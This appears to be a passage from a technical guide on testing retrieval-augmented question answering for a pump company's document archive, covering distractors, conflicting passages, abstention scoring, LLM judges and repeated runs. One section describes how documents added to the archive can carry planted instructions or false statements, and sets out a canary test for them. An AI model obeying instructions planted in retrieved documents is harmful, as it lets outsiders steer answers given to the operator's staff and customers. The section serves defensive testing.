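A gap of 2 points is small, because the best of five positions would beat the worst by some margin even if position had no effect. Most models still did slightly better with the answer at either end, and the differences shrank further when models reasoned before answering. The order of the chunks is therefore a minor concern for a large current model reading English text. However, the other 19 documents were random, so they were less likely to be mistaken for the right one than real search results would be. *Lost at the End* (2026) also still finds an advantage for early passages when models answer questions about images using retrieved documents. The pump company can easily check its own system by placing the gold chunk first, fifth and tenth.

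Distractors reduce accuracy more than unrelated text does. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) kept the prompt length fixed and gradually replaced unrelated text with distractors. Accuracy fell steeply at first and then levelled off. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total accuracy loss on one question set had occurred by the time distractors made up 10% of the text.

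Their explanation is that passages compete for the model's attention, a set of weights that add up to 1. Suppose that an unrelated passage attracts a thousandth as much attention as the gold passage, and a distractor a third as much. In simplified form, the share that goes to the gold passage is:

share = 1 / (1 + unrelated passages / 1,000 + distractors / 3)

With 100 unrelated passages, the gold passage gets 91% of the attention. Replacing ten of them with distractors reduces its share to 23%, and replacing the other 90 as well reduces it to 3%. The first ten distractors cause most of the drop, so removing half the distractors from a long prompt achieves little. Gao and colleagues found that filtering helped mainly by making the prompt shorter. They tested open models with 7 to 80 billion parameters, so stronger models may be less affected. A very small experiment in *Context Poisoning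 as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) had a similar result. With 50 irrelevant passages, accuracy fell from 15 out of 15 to 10 when one of them was easy to confuse with the right passage, and to 5 when two were.

Length alone is now a smaller problem, at least for the strongest models. *SagaScale* (2026) asks questions about whole novels, and most of the 2025 models it tested got worse as the books got longer, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. *GraphNIAH* (2026) extended prompts from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna's score stayed between 38% and 44%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 71% to 60%, a drop that could be due to chance. The type of filler also made little difference, but the types included essays, code and Wikipedia text, all presumably easy to tell apart from the graph data the questions were about.

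Ten chunks of 400 tokens add up to only 4,000 tokens, so if the pump company's answers get worse as k rises, a model with a larger input limit probably won't help.

### When passages conflict

A passage can mislead because it is false, or because it is true but applies to something else, such as the P-45 or last year's prices. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds in *MisleadQA*, using 959 multiple-choice questions. A question might ask for California's minimum wage in 2015. The true passage gives the correct figure for 2016, and the false passage gives the 2016 figure as the 2015 wage, so both point to the same wrong answer.

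The tests covered six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and included only questions that each model could answer without passages. The table shows how often the models switched to the wrong answer.

| Passages in the prompt | True but inapplicable | False |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading passage alone | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| Gold passage first, then the misleading one | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Misleading passage first, then the gold one | 1.4% | 38.1% |

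Judging by the first column, chunks about the wrong pump should do the pump company little harm as long as the right chunk is also there, but they are dangerous without it. The 29.3% may be too low for private documents, since these models knew the correct answers and could have ignored the passage. But one model was misled far more often than the other five, which averaged about 21%. Real chunks are also longer than the single statements in this test and may not name the pump or year they apply to.

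The order of the passages made a large difference only when one of them was false. This effect differs from the one in *Lost in the Middle* because here two passages give conflicting answers to the same question. The passages came after the question, so the first passage was also the closest to the question, and a different prompt layout might change the result. The company should test each conflicting pair in both orders.

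Wang and colleagues then told the models to use only applicable passages and to abstain if these were missing or in conflict. When the models received only the inapplicable passage, wrong answers fell by about half and abstentions rose from 12% to 78%. But accuracy with the gold passage alone fell from 98.7% to 91.3%, a drop that a company would miss if it tested the instruction only with inapplicable passages.

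Models also have to choose between a passage and their own knowledge when the two conflict. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models a false sentence about a film or person, then asked about that fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false claim 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. Without the sentence, they had answered only 52% and 62% of the questions correctly, so they often had no correct answer for it to override. But they followed the false sentence nearly as often for very well-known subjects. When the prompt said that the document might contain errors and that the model should use its own knowledge, the rates fell to 8% for Claude and 6% for GPT-5.5, but only to 71% for DeepSeek V3.

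For a company archive, the model should usually follow the document, because its training data on pump warranties may be out of date or come from another manufacturer. A simple test is to change the P-40's warranty from 24 to 30 months everywhere in the gold passage. If the model still answers 24 months, it isn't using the passage. The prompt should not encourage the model to overrule documents in general, since that would make it less likely to follow the company's documents.

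The company has to decide in advance what a good answer is when documents conflict. If two price lists have dates, the answer should use the current one. If the warranty depends on when the customer bought the pump, the answer should give both periods or ask for the date. If two undated documents disagree, the answer should report the disagreement. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 noticed the contradiction in every task that contained one, while many other models relied on one source without checking it against the others.

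### Scoring answers and abstentions

Ordinary accuracy treats an abstention as a failure, so a system that guesses can only gain. A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −3, and two systems each receive 100 questions:

| System | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy | Penalty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80% | 80 − 3 × 20 = 20 |
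| B | 70 | 25 | 5 | 70% | 70 − 3 × 5 = 55 |

A has the higher accuracy, but B has a much better penalty score. With a penalty of x, A scores 80 − 20x and B scores 70 − 5x, so B is ahead whenever x is more than two thirds.

The penalty also determines how confident a system should be before it answers. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score from giving it is:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3

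If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −3 and abstaining scores 0, a model whose answer has probability p of being correct can expect to score 4p − 3 by answering. Answering is therefore better than abstaining only if p is above 75%. For a penalty of x, the threshold is x / (x + 1), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

The company should base the penalty on the consequences of an error. If a wrong warranty promise does as much harm as nine correct answers do good, the penalty should be 9. The company may also want a lower penalty for maintenance intervals than for contracts. Abstentions should lose some points too, because an agent then has to search the archive by hand. If each abstention loses 0.2 points, the threshold with a penalty of 3 falls from 75% to 70%. A threshold is useful in a running system only if the model's stated confidence is realistic,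 so that answers with a confidence of 80% are right about 80% of the time. The company can check this on its test questions. Whatever penalty it chooses, it should also report the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, because very different systems can have the same score.

### Canary questions in commercial products

In August 2026, *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) applied a penalty score to three commercial products: CustomGPT.ai's product with Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's file search with GPT-5.4, and Google's File Search with Gemini 3 Flash. It also tested GPT-5.4 without retrieval for comparison. All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai.

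The test used 1,000 short factual questions from a public benchmark, SimpleQA-Verified, with one web document collected for each. A check found that 18 of the documents did not contain the answer. Those 18 questions were kept as "knowledge-gap canaries", which a system that relies on its documents should decline to answer. Every product received the same documents and answered every question three times. Three judge models from different companies scored the answers without being told which product had written them.

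This study deducted 4 points for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 80%. It also deducted 4 points for any answer to a canary question, even a correct one.

| System | Right | Abstained | Right when it answered | Canaries answered | Average penalty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 22.2% | 0.862 |
| Google | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 98.1% | 0.793 |
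| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 16.7% | 0.767 |
| GPT-5.4 without retrieval | 28.6% | 16.0% | 34.0% | Not counted | −1.933 |

The products were about equally reliable when they answered, but Google's almost never abstained. It answered 53 of the 54 canary trials and got 33 right, presumably using facts the model had learned in training. This looks like a strength on public facts, but the model wouldn't have learned what private contracts say. Do Rosario and colleagues expect that it would make up answers about them, though they didn't test this.

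The contrast between Google's product and the others is large enough to trust despite the small number of canaries. The difference between OpenAI's product and CustomGPT.ai is only about one question out of 18, which is too small to trust. CustomGPT.ai's caution also had a drawback, since it abstained more than three times as often as OpenAI's product overall, mostly when its search had returned no sources.

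The employer's product came last of the three, so the scoring didn't obviously favour it. With a penalty of 9, the employer's product overtakes Google's, by 0.645 to 0.588, but only because correct answers to canaries count as errors. Under the ordinary rule, Google's would stay ahead, by about 0.70 to 0.67. Counting those answers as errors is fairer for a contract archive, where an answer without a source is worthless, than for a general help desk.

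OpenAI's and Google's products were instructed to decline when the documents lacked the answer, but CustomGPT.ai's was not, because of an oversight that the company's employees discovered afterwards. Google's product ignored the instruction almost completely. It might behave differently with the larger Gemini model, which Do Rosario and colleagues couldn't use because of a daily limit on requests.

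The pump company will need more than 18 canaries. It can make more by removing all the evidence for some answerable questions from a test copy of the index and asking those questions again. The company can then compare the system's responses to each question with and without the evidence to see whether it abstains because the evidence is missing.

### Instructions and false statements in documents

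Anyone who can add a document to the archive can influence the answers, and that may include suppliers and customers whose emails end up there. A document can contain false statements, or instructions that the model may follow as if they came from its operator. Setiawan cites an earlier attack in which five specially written passages per question produced the attacker's chosen answer more than 90% of the time.

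A short test can show whether the model follows instructions planted in documents. In a separate copy of the index, the company can add a sentence to several documents telling the model to end its answer with a particular nonsense word, then ask questions that retrieve those documents. If the word appears, the model has followed an instruction from a document. The tester should vary the wording and position of the sentence, and ask the same questions without it to check that the system still answers normally. If the system can also send emails or change records, the tester has to connect those tools to dummy accounts and check the system's actions as well as its text.

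To test how the model handles false statements, the company can plant a document that gives the P-40 36 months of cover, then ask about the warranty with and without the genuine policy in the index. When Setiawan put an altered passage among four distractors, small models told to abstain still answered 41.6% of the questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. A second check, which compared each answer with the model's answer without passages, lowered the share of questions answered to 13.3% but also rejected many correct answers. This check would be little help with private facts, because the model has no knowledge of its own to compare.

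No model can tell from a convincing document alone that a warranty period is false. Better prompts may make the model less likely to follow planted instructions, but the company has to protect against false statements mainly by controlling who can add or edit documents and by ranking official policies above emails and minutes. It should repeat the test with those controls on, using an account with no more rights than a supplier would have.

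## Scoring answers and checking the scorer

Testing ten configurations on 400 questions produces 4,000 answers, which would take a person 200 hours to grade at three minutes each. Most teams leave at least part of the grading to software, often an LLM judge, and its mistakes affect every comparison they make.

### Four qualities of an answer

An answer is correct if its statements are true, and complete if it includes everything the user needs. It is grounded if the retrieved passages support its claims. Its citations are accurate if each cited passage supports the claim beside it.

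Suppose an agent asks how long the P-40's warranty lasts. The prompt contains the current policy (24 months from installation, but six months if used with seawater), an expired policy (12 months), and a page of the manual that doesn't mention warranties.

| Answer | Correct | Grounded | Complete | Accurate citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months, citing the expired policy | No | Yes | No | Yes |
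| 24 months, citing the current policy | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 24 months, or six on seawater, citing the manual | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The first answer faithfully summarizes an outdated document, so a company that measured only groundedness and citations would give it full marks. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) also separates faithfulness from correctness, because the retrieved text may be wrong.

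### Comparing words

Exact match, the simplest score, typically ignores capital letters, punctuation and articles. Token F1 gives partial credit. Precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference answer, recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, and F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference answer is "24 months from the date of installation", the wrong answer "12 months from the date of installation" scores 0.83 on word overlap because it shares five of the reference's six words, not counting "the". The right answer "The P-40 is covered for 24 months" scores only 0.33 because it shares two of the six.

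Word overlap can still be useful on average. In *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, METEOR, an old overlap measure, correlated surprisingly well with human grades. To check warranty periods and pressures, the pump company would do better with a rule that looks for the required number and unit. Such a rule needs no language model.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Longer answers can be partly right, so many tools first ask a language model to break them into short claims and then check each claim separately. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, introduced a widely used set of such scores, now usually written RAGAS. It needs no reference answers and computes three things:

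- Faithfulness, its name for groundedness, is the number of claims that the retrieved text supports, divided by the total number of claims.
- Answer relevance starts from the answer. A model writes several questions that the answer could be responding to, and the score is their average cosine similarity to the real question.
- Context relevance is the share of sentences in the retrieved text that a model picks out as necessary for answering.

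None of the three measures correctness. If the system retrieves the expired policy and answers "The P-40 has 12 months of cover", faithfulness is 1. Answer relevance is also high, because the obvious question for that answer is how long the P-40's warranty lasts.

Es and colleagues tested the RAGAS scores on 50 questions about Wikipedia pages. The scores agreed with human annotators about which option was better in 95% of comparisons for faithfulness, 78% for answer relevance and 70% for context relevance. The faithfulness test was easy, since one answer in each pair came from a model that wasn't given the page.

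*RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) adds a reference answer, so it can also score correctness and completeness. Suppose the system's answer contains four claims, three of which the reference supports, and the reference contains five claims, three of which appear in the answer. Precision is 3/4, recall is 3/5 and F1 is 0.67. RAGChecker also compares the claims with the retrieved chunks to measure what share of the reference's claims the retriever found, and what share of those the generator used.

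The same comparison shows where unmatched claims come from. The table gives the results, averaged over ten datasets, for BM25 with GPT-4, one of the eight systems in the study. A chunk counts as relevant if it contains at least one claim from the reference.

| Claims in the system's answers | Share |
|---|---|
| In the reference answer | 61.0% |
| Not in the reference, but in a relevant chunk | 26.2% |
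| Not in the reference, but in an irrelevant chunk | 4.1% |
| Not in the reference or any chunk | 8.7% |

The retrieved chunks supported 87.9% of the claims, but only 61.0% counted as correct. The true share was probably higher, because RAGChecker counts every claim missing from the reference as an error, including accurate extra detail. Groundedness can also improve while precision gets worse. When Ru and colleagues told the generators to stay faithful to the passages, make full use of them and ignore noise, groundedness rose from 92.2% to 93.6%, but the share of unmatched claims taken from the chunks also rose, from 35.4% to 38.1%.

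### Scoring against a list of required facts

For questions with long answers, a single reference answer is often too narrow. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organizes, instead uses lists of facts called nuggets. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, describe how a method that TREC introduced in 2003 works with language models:

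1. An assessor or a model reads the relevant documents and lists short facts that a good answer might contain.
2. It marks each fact as "vital" if a good answer must include it, and "okay" if the fact is merely useful.
3. It reads each system's answer and marks whether the answer supports each fact fully, partly or not at all.

For the warranty question, the vital facts could be that cover lasts 24 months, that it starts at installation, and that it lasts only six months on seawater. An okay fact might be that the customer needs proof of installation. The answer "24 months, but less on seawater" fully supports the first vital fact and partly supports the third. If partial support earns half a point, the answer scores 1.5 out of 3 on the vital facts.

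This score measures only completeness. An answer with all three facts and an invented promise of free collection would score 3 out of 3, so the company also needs to check groundedness or citations. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation that compared each sentence of an answer with the documents it cited. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes a related but stricter evaluation, in which a fact earned credit only if the sentence containing it was grounded in its citations. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) presents a way to check citations claim by claim, which is useful when a citation supports only part of a sentence.

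### Grading with a written rubric

Quentin Brabant, the author of *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, works at the telecoms company Orange. Two employees graded a system's answers to 96 business questions with this rubric, given here in shortened form:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Factual and relevant, with the right amount of detail |
| 4 | Factual, but with too little useful detail or too much unimportant detail |
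| 3 | Partly correct, or "I don't know" when the reference has the answer |
| 2 | Factually incorrect |
| 1 | Off-topic |

The two sets of grades had a high correlation (0.85), though both graders were specialists in language models and one had helped write the questions. The pump company shouldn't copy the order of the grades, because a false warranty promise that may reach a customer is worse than an off-topic answer that wastes an agent's time. A single grade also doesn't show why an answer scored low, so separate yes/no decisions on the four qualities are more useful. The company can apply its penalty for wrong answers afterwards.

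### How well automatic scores match human judgments

Ru and colleagues asked people to compare 280 pairs of answers. The correlation with people's overall preferences was 0.62 for RAGChecker, 0.48 for the best RAGAS measure and 0.43 for a word-overlap measure. The best RAGAS measure compared the answer with a reference and was not one of the original three RAGAS measures. The two human annotators had a correlation of 0.70 with each other.

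More recent assessments of RAGAS seem to disagree. *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) reports correlations with human judgments of 0.24 to 0.44 on closed questions and 0.14 to 0.28 on open-ended ones, although the paper promotes a rival measure. In *ragR* (2026), which describes a version of RAGAS for the R programming language, the scores matched the annotators' on 80% to 99% of items, depending on the measure and experiment.

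Part of the explanation may be that percentage agreement and correlation measure different things. If 90% of answers are grounded, a judge that passes every answer agrees with people 90% of the time but can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Even AC1, the chance-adjusted measure that *ragR* uses, would be 0.89 for such a judge. The company should therefore check how many of the incorrect answers a judge accepts.

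A judge's correlation with human grades can also mislead. In Brabant's study, RAGChecker's measures correlated very strongly with the human grades, while groundedness scores correlated only weakly, as expected, since they don't use the reference answer. But Brabant points out that a measure of how easy each question is would also correlate with the grades, even though it would give every system the same score. Testing the judge on at least two systems' answers to the same questions reduces this problem.

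LLM judges also have biases. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to choose between two answers, then swapped their order. It gave the same verdict both times in only about two thirds of cases. Two other judges preferred answers padded with repetition more than 90% of the time. Judges may also favour answers from their own model family, though the early evidence for this was weak. The company can run each comparison in both orders, count a win only if the verdicts agree, and use a judge from a different family than the generator. It should still expect judges to disagree, as the two in Mohammadi's study did when checking for overstatements.

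Agreement can be very poor in some subjects. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judges with Youden's J:

J = share of correct answers accepted + share of incorrect answers rejected − 1

A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that decides at random has a J of 0. Two judges graded two models' answers to exam questions. In mathematics, J was between 0.40 and 0.67. In biology, it was 0.38 and 0.53 for answers by Qwen 2.5, but only 0.09 and 0.18 for answers by Gemma 3. The answers didn't come from RAG systems, and a judge given a reference answer might do better. But the biology results show that the same judge can do moderately well on one model's answers and little better than chance on another's.

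### Whether judges can replace human assessors

The best argument for replacing human judges with a model is that the model's errors may average out over many questions. In TREC's 2024 evaluation, with entries from dozens of teams, Pradeep and colleagues found strong agreement between fully automatic and human-based scores for whole systems. Agreement was even stronger when people helped compile the list of facts and the model only checked answers against it. Agreement was weaker for individual questions, and Pradeep and colleagues say more work is necessary before the method can reliably diagnose particular failures.

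Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023), in *ARES*, also argued that evaluation can work with few human labels. ARES generates questions and answers from the company's own documents, including deliberately wrong ones, and uses them to train three small judge models. One checks whether a passage is relevant to the question, another whether the answer is faithful to the passage, and the third whether the answer is relevant. ARES then corrects the judges' scores using at least 150 or so human labels. With 300 labels, it ranked nine systems more accurately than human labels alone did with 150 per system, or 1,350 in total.

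However, the nine systems were artificial. Saad-Falcon and colleagues made them by mixing right and wrong examples from the same pool in different proportions, so the judges' error rates were presumably about the same for all nine. Averaging helps to rank systems only when those rates are similar. Suppose system A is right 75% of the time and B 80%, and a judge accepts 95% of the correct answers from both. If it accepts 40% of A's wrong answers but only 10% of B's, perhaps because A's are longer and more fluent, it passes 81% of A's answers and 78% of B's. A then scores higher despite being worse, and testing on more questions won't correct the ranking.

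Replacement therefore seems reasonable for narrowing down configurations that differ only in chunk size or k, since the same generator writes all the answers. It is much riskier for choosing between generators, approving a release, or judging whether a particular warranty answer is right.

### Correcting a judge's pass rate

People can label a sample of answers to measure how often the judge is wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula from 1978 that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. A judge passes some correct answers and some incorrect ones, so:

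pass rate = accuracy × correct answers accepted + (1 − accuracy) × incorrect answers accepted

Suppose the judge passes 80% of all answers, and the labels show that it accepts 95% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones. Solving for accuracy gives:

accuracy = (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) ≈ 0.73

Suppose an automated judge passes 95% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. If it passes 80% of a system's answers, only about 73% of them are correct. The judge also makes improvements look smaller than they are. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the pass rate rises only from 78.5% to 84%.

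Such error rates are realistic. *The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini as a judge of three generators on questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles. The judge accepted 88% to 94% of the correct answers and 32% to 43% of the incorrect ones, so it passed 52% to 57% of all answers when only about 30% to 33% were correct. One table in the paper gives 21% as a share of correct answers, but the judge's error rates fit the higher figures. The judge was probably more accurate than these results indicate, because the study counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, including capitalization.

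The corrected figure is also less certain than it looks, because the error rates come from a sample. Say the company takes 2,200 questions from support tickets, with the recorded replies as reference answers. People label the system's answers to 200 of them, chosen at random, and find 140 correct and 60 incorrect. The judge accepts 133 of the 140 and 24 of the 60, and passes 80% of the other 2,000. In simplified form, the margin of error that Lee and colleagues give is:

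margin = 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 2,000 + 0.27² × 0.40 × 0.60 / 60 + 0.73² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 140) / 0.55 ≈ 0.084

The three terms are the uncertainties in the pass rate, the rate at which the judge accepts incorrect answers, and the rate at which it accepts correct ones. Dividing by the judge's J, 0.55, magnifies all three. The resulting estimate is 73%, give or take 8.4 points. The 200 human labels alone give 70%, give or take 6.4 points, so the company would have had a more precise estimate without the judge.

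According to Lee and colleagues' formula, when a system is right 80% of the time, its judge must be right about 89% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers before the judge's corrected score beats the same number of human labels. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena, where judges predict which of two answers people prefer, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

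### Prediction-powered inference

The correction above wastes information, since it uses the labels to measure the judge and ignores the fact that 70% of a random sample was correct. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses both. It measures how far the judge is off on the labelled answers and applies that difference to the unlabelled ones. On the labelled answers, people passed 70% and the judge passed 78.5% (157 of 200):

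accuracy = 0.80 + (0.70 − 0.785) = 0.715

The interval has two sources of uncertainty, the difference between people and judge on the labelled answers and the judge's pass rate on the rest. Each is a variance divided by a number of answers:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.148 / 200 + 0.16 / 2,000) ≈ 0.056

A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative:

accuracy = human pass rate + weight × (judge's pass rate on unlabelled answers − its pass rate on labelled answers)

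The software picks the weight that makes the interval narrowest. Here that weight is about 0.62, which gives an estimate of 71%, give or take 5.2 points. Getting the same margin without a judge would take about 300 human labels, so the judge's 2,000 verdicts replace about 100 of them. Von Däniken and colleagues gained even less with a related method. Adding 5,000 answers scored only by the judge to 200 labelled ones narrowed their interval for the share of correct answers from 12.5 to 11.5 points.

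PPI corrects the average but not the judge's individual verdicts. On one set of dialogues, ARES estimated that 47.8% of the answers were grounded, close to the true 45.8%, although its judge was right about only 62.5% of them. PPI requires the labelled answers to be a random sample of the ones the company wants to score. If the company deliberately labels extra wrong answers, or uses labels from a month when the system was better, its estimate will be biased. Lee and colleagues show that the older formula still works in those cases if the judge's error rates have stayed the same.

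That condition may fail when the generator changes, so each generator needs its own labelled sample. In Fiedler's biology test, correcting both models' scores with one model's error rates produced a confident result in favour of the wrong model.

### Setting up a judge and keeping it valid

The company starts by writing the rubric, with a yes/no decision for each quality and examples from its own archive. It has to decide in advance how to score awkward cases, such as whether an answer that omits the seawater exception is incorrect or just incomplete. It also needs a rule for abstentions. Software can find abstentions that use the agreed sentence, but a person has to look for vaguer refusals.

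Two people then label the same 200 random answers without seeing each other's decisions. Cohen's kappa measures how far they agree beyond chance. If they agree on 184 answers, and each passes 140, chance alone would produce agreement on 58%:

kappa = (0.92 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.81

That is good agreement. If kappa were 0.4, the labels would be too unreliable for testing a judge, and the company should rewrite the rubric first. The two labellers discuss the 16 disagreements and agree on a final label for each.

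To calibrate the judge, the company gives it the rubric and reference answers and adjusts its prompt on a separate set of about 100 labelled answers. The company then runs the judge once on the 200 answers and records how many of the correct and incorrect ones the judge accepts. The 40% figure has a margin of error of 12 percentage points because there are only 60 incorrect answers. If the judge looks usable, labelling more incorrect answers will give a better idea of what it misses, but the company should leave these extra labels out of the PPI calculation.

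The company then fixes the judge's model version, prompt and settings, and stores them with every result. Providers sometimes change a model without changing its name, so the company should rerun the judge on the labelled answers every month or so and compare the verdicts with the stored ones. If the judge changes, the company has to rescore the old answers before comparing their scores with those of new answers.

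A new generator, answer prompt or answer format requires new labels, even if the judge is the same. Suppose the company labels new answers after switching generators and finds that the judge now accepts 20% of the incorrect ones instead of 40%. If accuracy had stayed at 73%, the raw pass rate would have fallen from 80% to about 75%, and the new generator would have looked worse even though it was just as accurate.

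## Repeating runs and tracing wrong answers to a stage

The tests so far score one answer per question, but the same system may answer the same question differently the next time. Language models usually generate text partly at random, and in an agentic system that includes the model's searches. The pump company therefore needs to know which answers change from run to run, and which stage to fix when an answer is wrong every time.

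### The same question ten times

In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), all of Adobe, tested a deployed agentic system that answers questions about product documentation and can run several searches at once. They ran 739 questions ten times each with the same model, documents and settings, and checked whether each run retrieved the page known to contain the answer.

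The system found the right page in 61.5% of the 7,390 runs. It found the page at least once for 69.4% of the questions, and in all ten runs for 50.9%. If every question had an independent 61.5% chance in each run, success in all ten would be very rare:

0.615¹⁰ ≈ 0.008

Fewer than 1% of the questions would then succeed every time, and almost all would succeed at least once. The actual results are quite different.

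| Right page found | Share of questions | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| In all ten runs | 50.9% | 376 |
| In some runs | 18.5% | 137 |
| In no run | 30.6% | 226 |

More than four fifths of the questions had the same outcome in every run. For the rest, the system found the page in about 57% of runs. Failing to find the page doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, because another page may contain the same information.

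Repeated runs make the average only slightly more precise. The margin of error for the 61.5% would be 3.5 points with one run per question, and it is about 3.2 with ten. Repeated runs are more useful for separating the three groups. The company can then work on the questions that always fail and treat the ones that sometimes fail as a consistency problem.

The share of questions that succeed in every run also depends on the number of runs. A question with a 90% chance of success will pass three runs out of three 73% of the time, but ten out of ten only 35% of the time. Two systems are comparable on this measure only if they had the same number of runs per question. Five runs per question may be enough for most of the pump company's test, but they would have a 59% chance of missing an error that occurs in one run out of ten. For questions about contracts and warranties, 20 runs would reduce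 that chance to 12%.

### Where two runs diverge

Gupta and colleagues ran each of 739 questions ten times, which gives 45 pairs of runs per question and 33,255 pairs in total. They used a language model to judge whether the two answers in each pair were equivalent. In 8,092 pairs (about 24%), the answers were not equivalent. For each of these pairs, they compared the logs of the two runs and recorded the first step that differed.

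| First difference between the runs | Share of differing pairs |
|---|---|
| Choice of tools or document collections | 5.9% |
| Searches | 43.9% |
| The model's written reasoning | 17.0% |
| Number of steps | 12.2% |
| Only the final answer | 18.0% |
| Other | 3.0% |

Nearly half of the search differences between runs were in the number of searches the model launched at the start. For example, when asked about a product's reporting features, it launched four searches in one run and three in another.

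Gupta and colleagues conclude that planning the searches is the main cause of inconsistency. That may be right, but the first difference between two runs isn't necessarily the reason their answers differ. Two runs could start with three and four searches, find the same pages, and diverge only when the model writes the answer. The researchers set aside pairs with equivalent answers, so it is unclear how often the number of searches differed in those pairs too. If it differed just as often, it would not explain why other answers disagreed. The shares also depend on similarity thresholds that the researchers chose by hand. Repeating the test with a fixed number of searches would show whether their conclusion is right, and they suggest this as future work.

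In 1,454 pairs, the searches matched and only the answers differed. Most of these differences were in completeness, but 185 pairs contained contradictory facts. One answer said that a certain type of test environment could not be reset, and another said that it could be, with caution. Automatic similarity scores can easily miss contradictions like this. The average similarity in meaning between two answers to the same question was 0.90 out of 1, even though a quarter of the pairs were not equivalent. Similarity in wording was only 0.49, so comparing the exact text would flag far too many pairs. For warranty periods and prices, the pump company can reuse its scoring rule that looks for the number and unit.

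### More complete but less grounded

Gupta and colleagues also compared the agentic system with a simpler one that searches once and then answers.

| Measure | One search | Agentic |
|---|---|---|
| Right page retrieved | 61.8% | 61.5% |
| Claims that are correct | 82.8% | 80.9% |
| Claims that the documents support | 95.7% | 82.9% |
| Completeness | 74.4% | 97.0% |

The two systems found the right page equally often, but the agentic system's answers were much more complete and less well grounded. After finding that page, the agentic system kept searching in 89.8% of runs. The extra material may have helped it cover more of the question and given it more chances to add claims the documents didn't support.

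GPT-4o assigned the scores in the last three rows, and nobody checked them against human judgments. Before paying for an agentic system because of a gain like this, the pump company should have people label a sample of answers from both systems.

### Replacing one stage at a time

Even people who work with these systems find it hard to tell whether an answer is inaccurate because the search missed the information or because the model misread it. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) report this difficulty in *RAGTrace*, based on interviews with 12 language-model researchers and specialists from other fields. They also built a visual tool for following passages from the search to the answer.

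A more direct method is to replace the output of each stage with a correct version and see when the answer becomes right. The tester first checks that the archive contains the answer and that the reference answer is correct, then works through the pipeline in order, keeping each correction in place:

1. Run the question five times without changes.
2. Replace the parsed text of the relevant pages with text that a person has corrected, and index it again.
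3. Replace the chunks from those pages with ones that keep the evidence whole, including any heading needed to understand it.
4. Put the gold passages at the top of the search results, and drop the lowest-ranked chunks so that the number stays the same.
5. Replace the whole prompt with one that contains only the question, the gold passages and a plain instruction.

The tester runs the question five times after each replacement and records the first replacement that corrects the answer. If none does, the fault is probably in the generator.

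Suppose an agent asks how long the P-40's warranty lasts on seawater. The system answers 24 months, but the policy says six. The rule and its exception are in different chunks, and the system passes ten chunks to the generator.

| What the tester has replaced | Rank of the exception | Correct answers in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23rd | 0 |
| Parsed text | 23rd | 0 |
| Parsed text and chunks | 2nd | 5 |

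The tester stops here and records a chunking failure. The exception ranked low because its chunk didn't name the pump, and it rose to second place once it shared a chunk with the rule and the heading.

The order of the replacements matters because inserting the gold passages repairs most failures from parsing, chunking and retrieval alike. It can identify a retrieval failure only after the tester has ruled out parsing and chunking. If the tester had inserted the gold passages first, the answer would also have become right, and the failure would have looked like a retrieval problem. The company might then have bought a reranker, which would still have had to score a chunk that doesn't mention the P-40.

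Repeating the runs makes it less likely that the tester will mistake luck for a repair. An answer that is right 40% of the time will be right in at least four of five runs about 9% of the time, even if nothing has been repaired. A sensible rule is to trace only answers that were right at most once in the five unchanged runs, and to count a repair only if at least four of the five new answers are right. If an answer was right more than once in the unchanged runs, the tester can instead compare the logs of a run that got it right and one that got it wrong.

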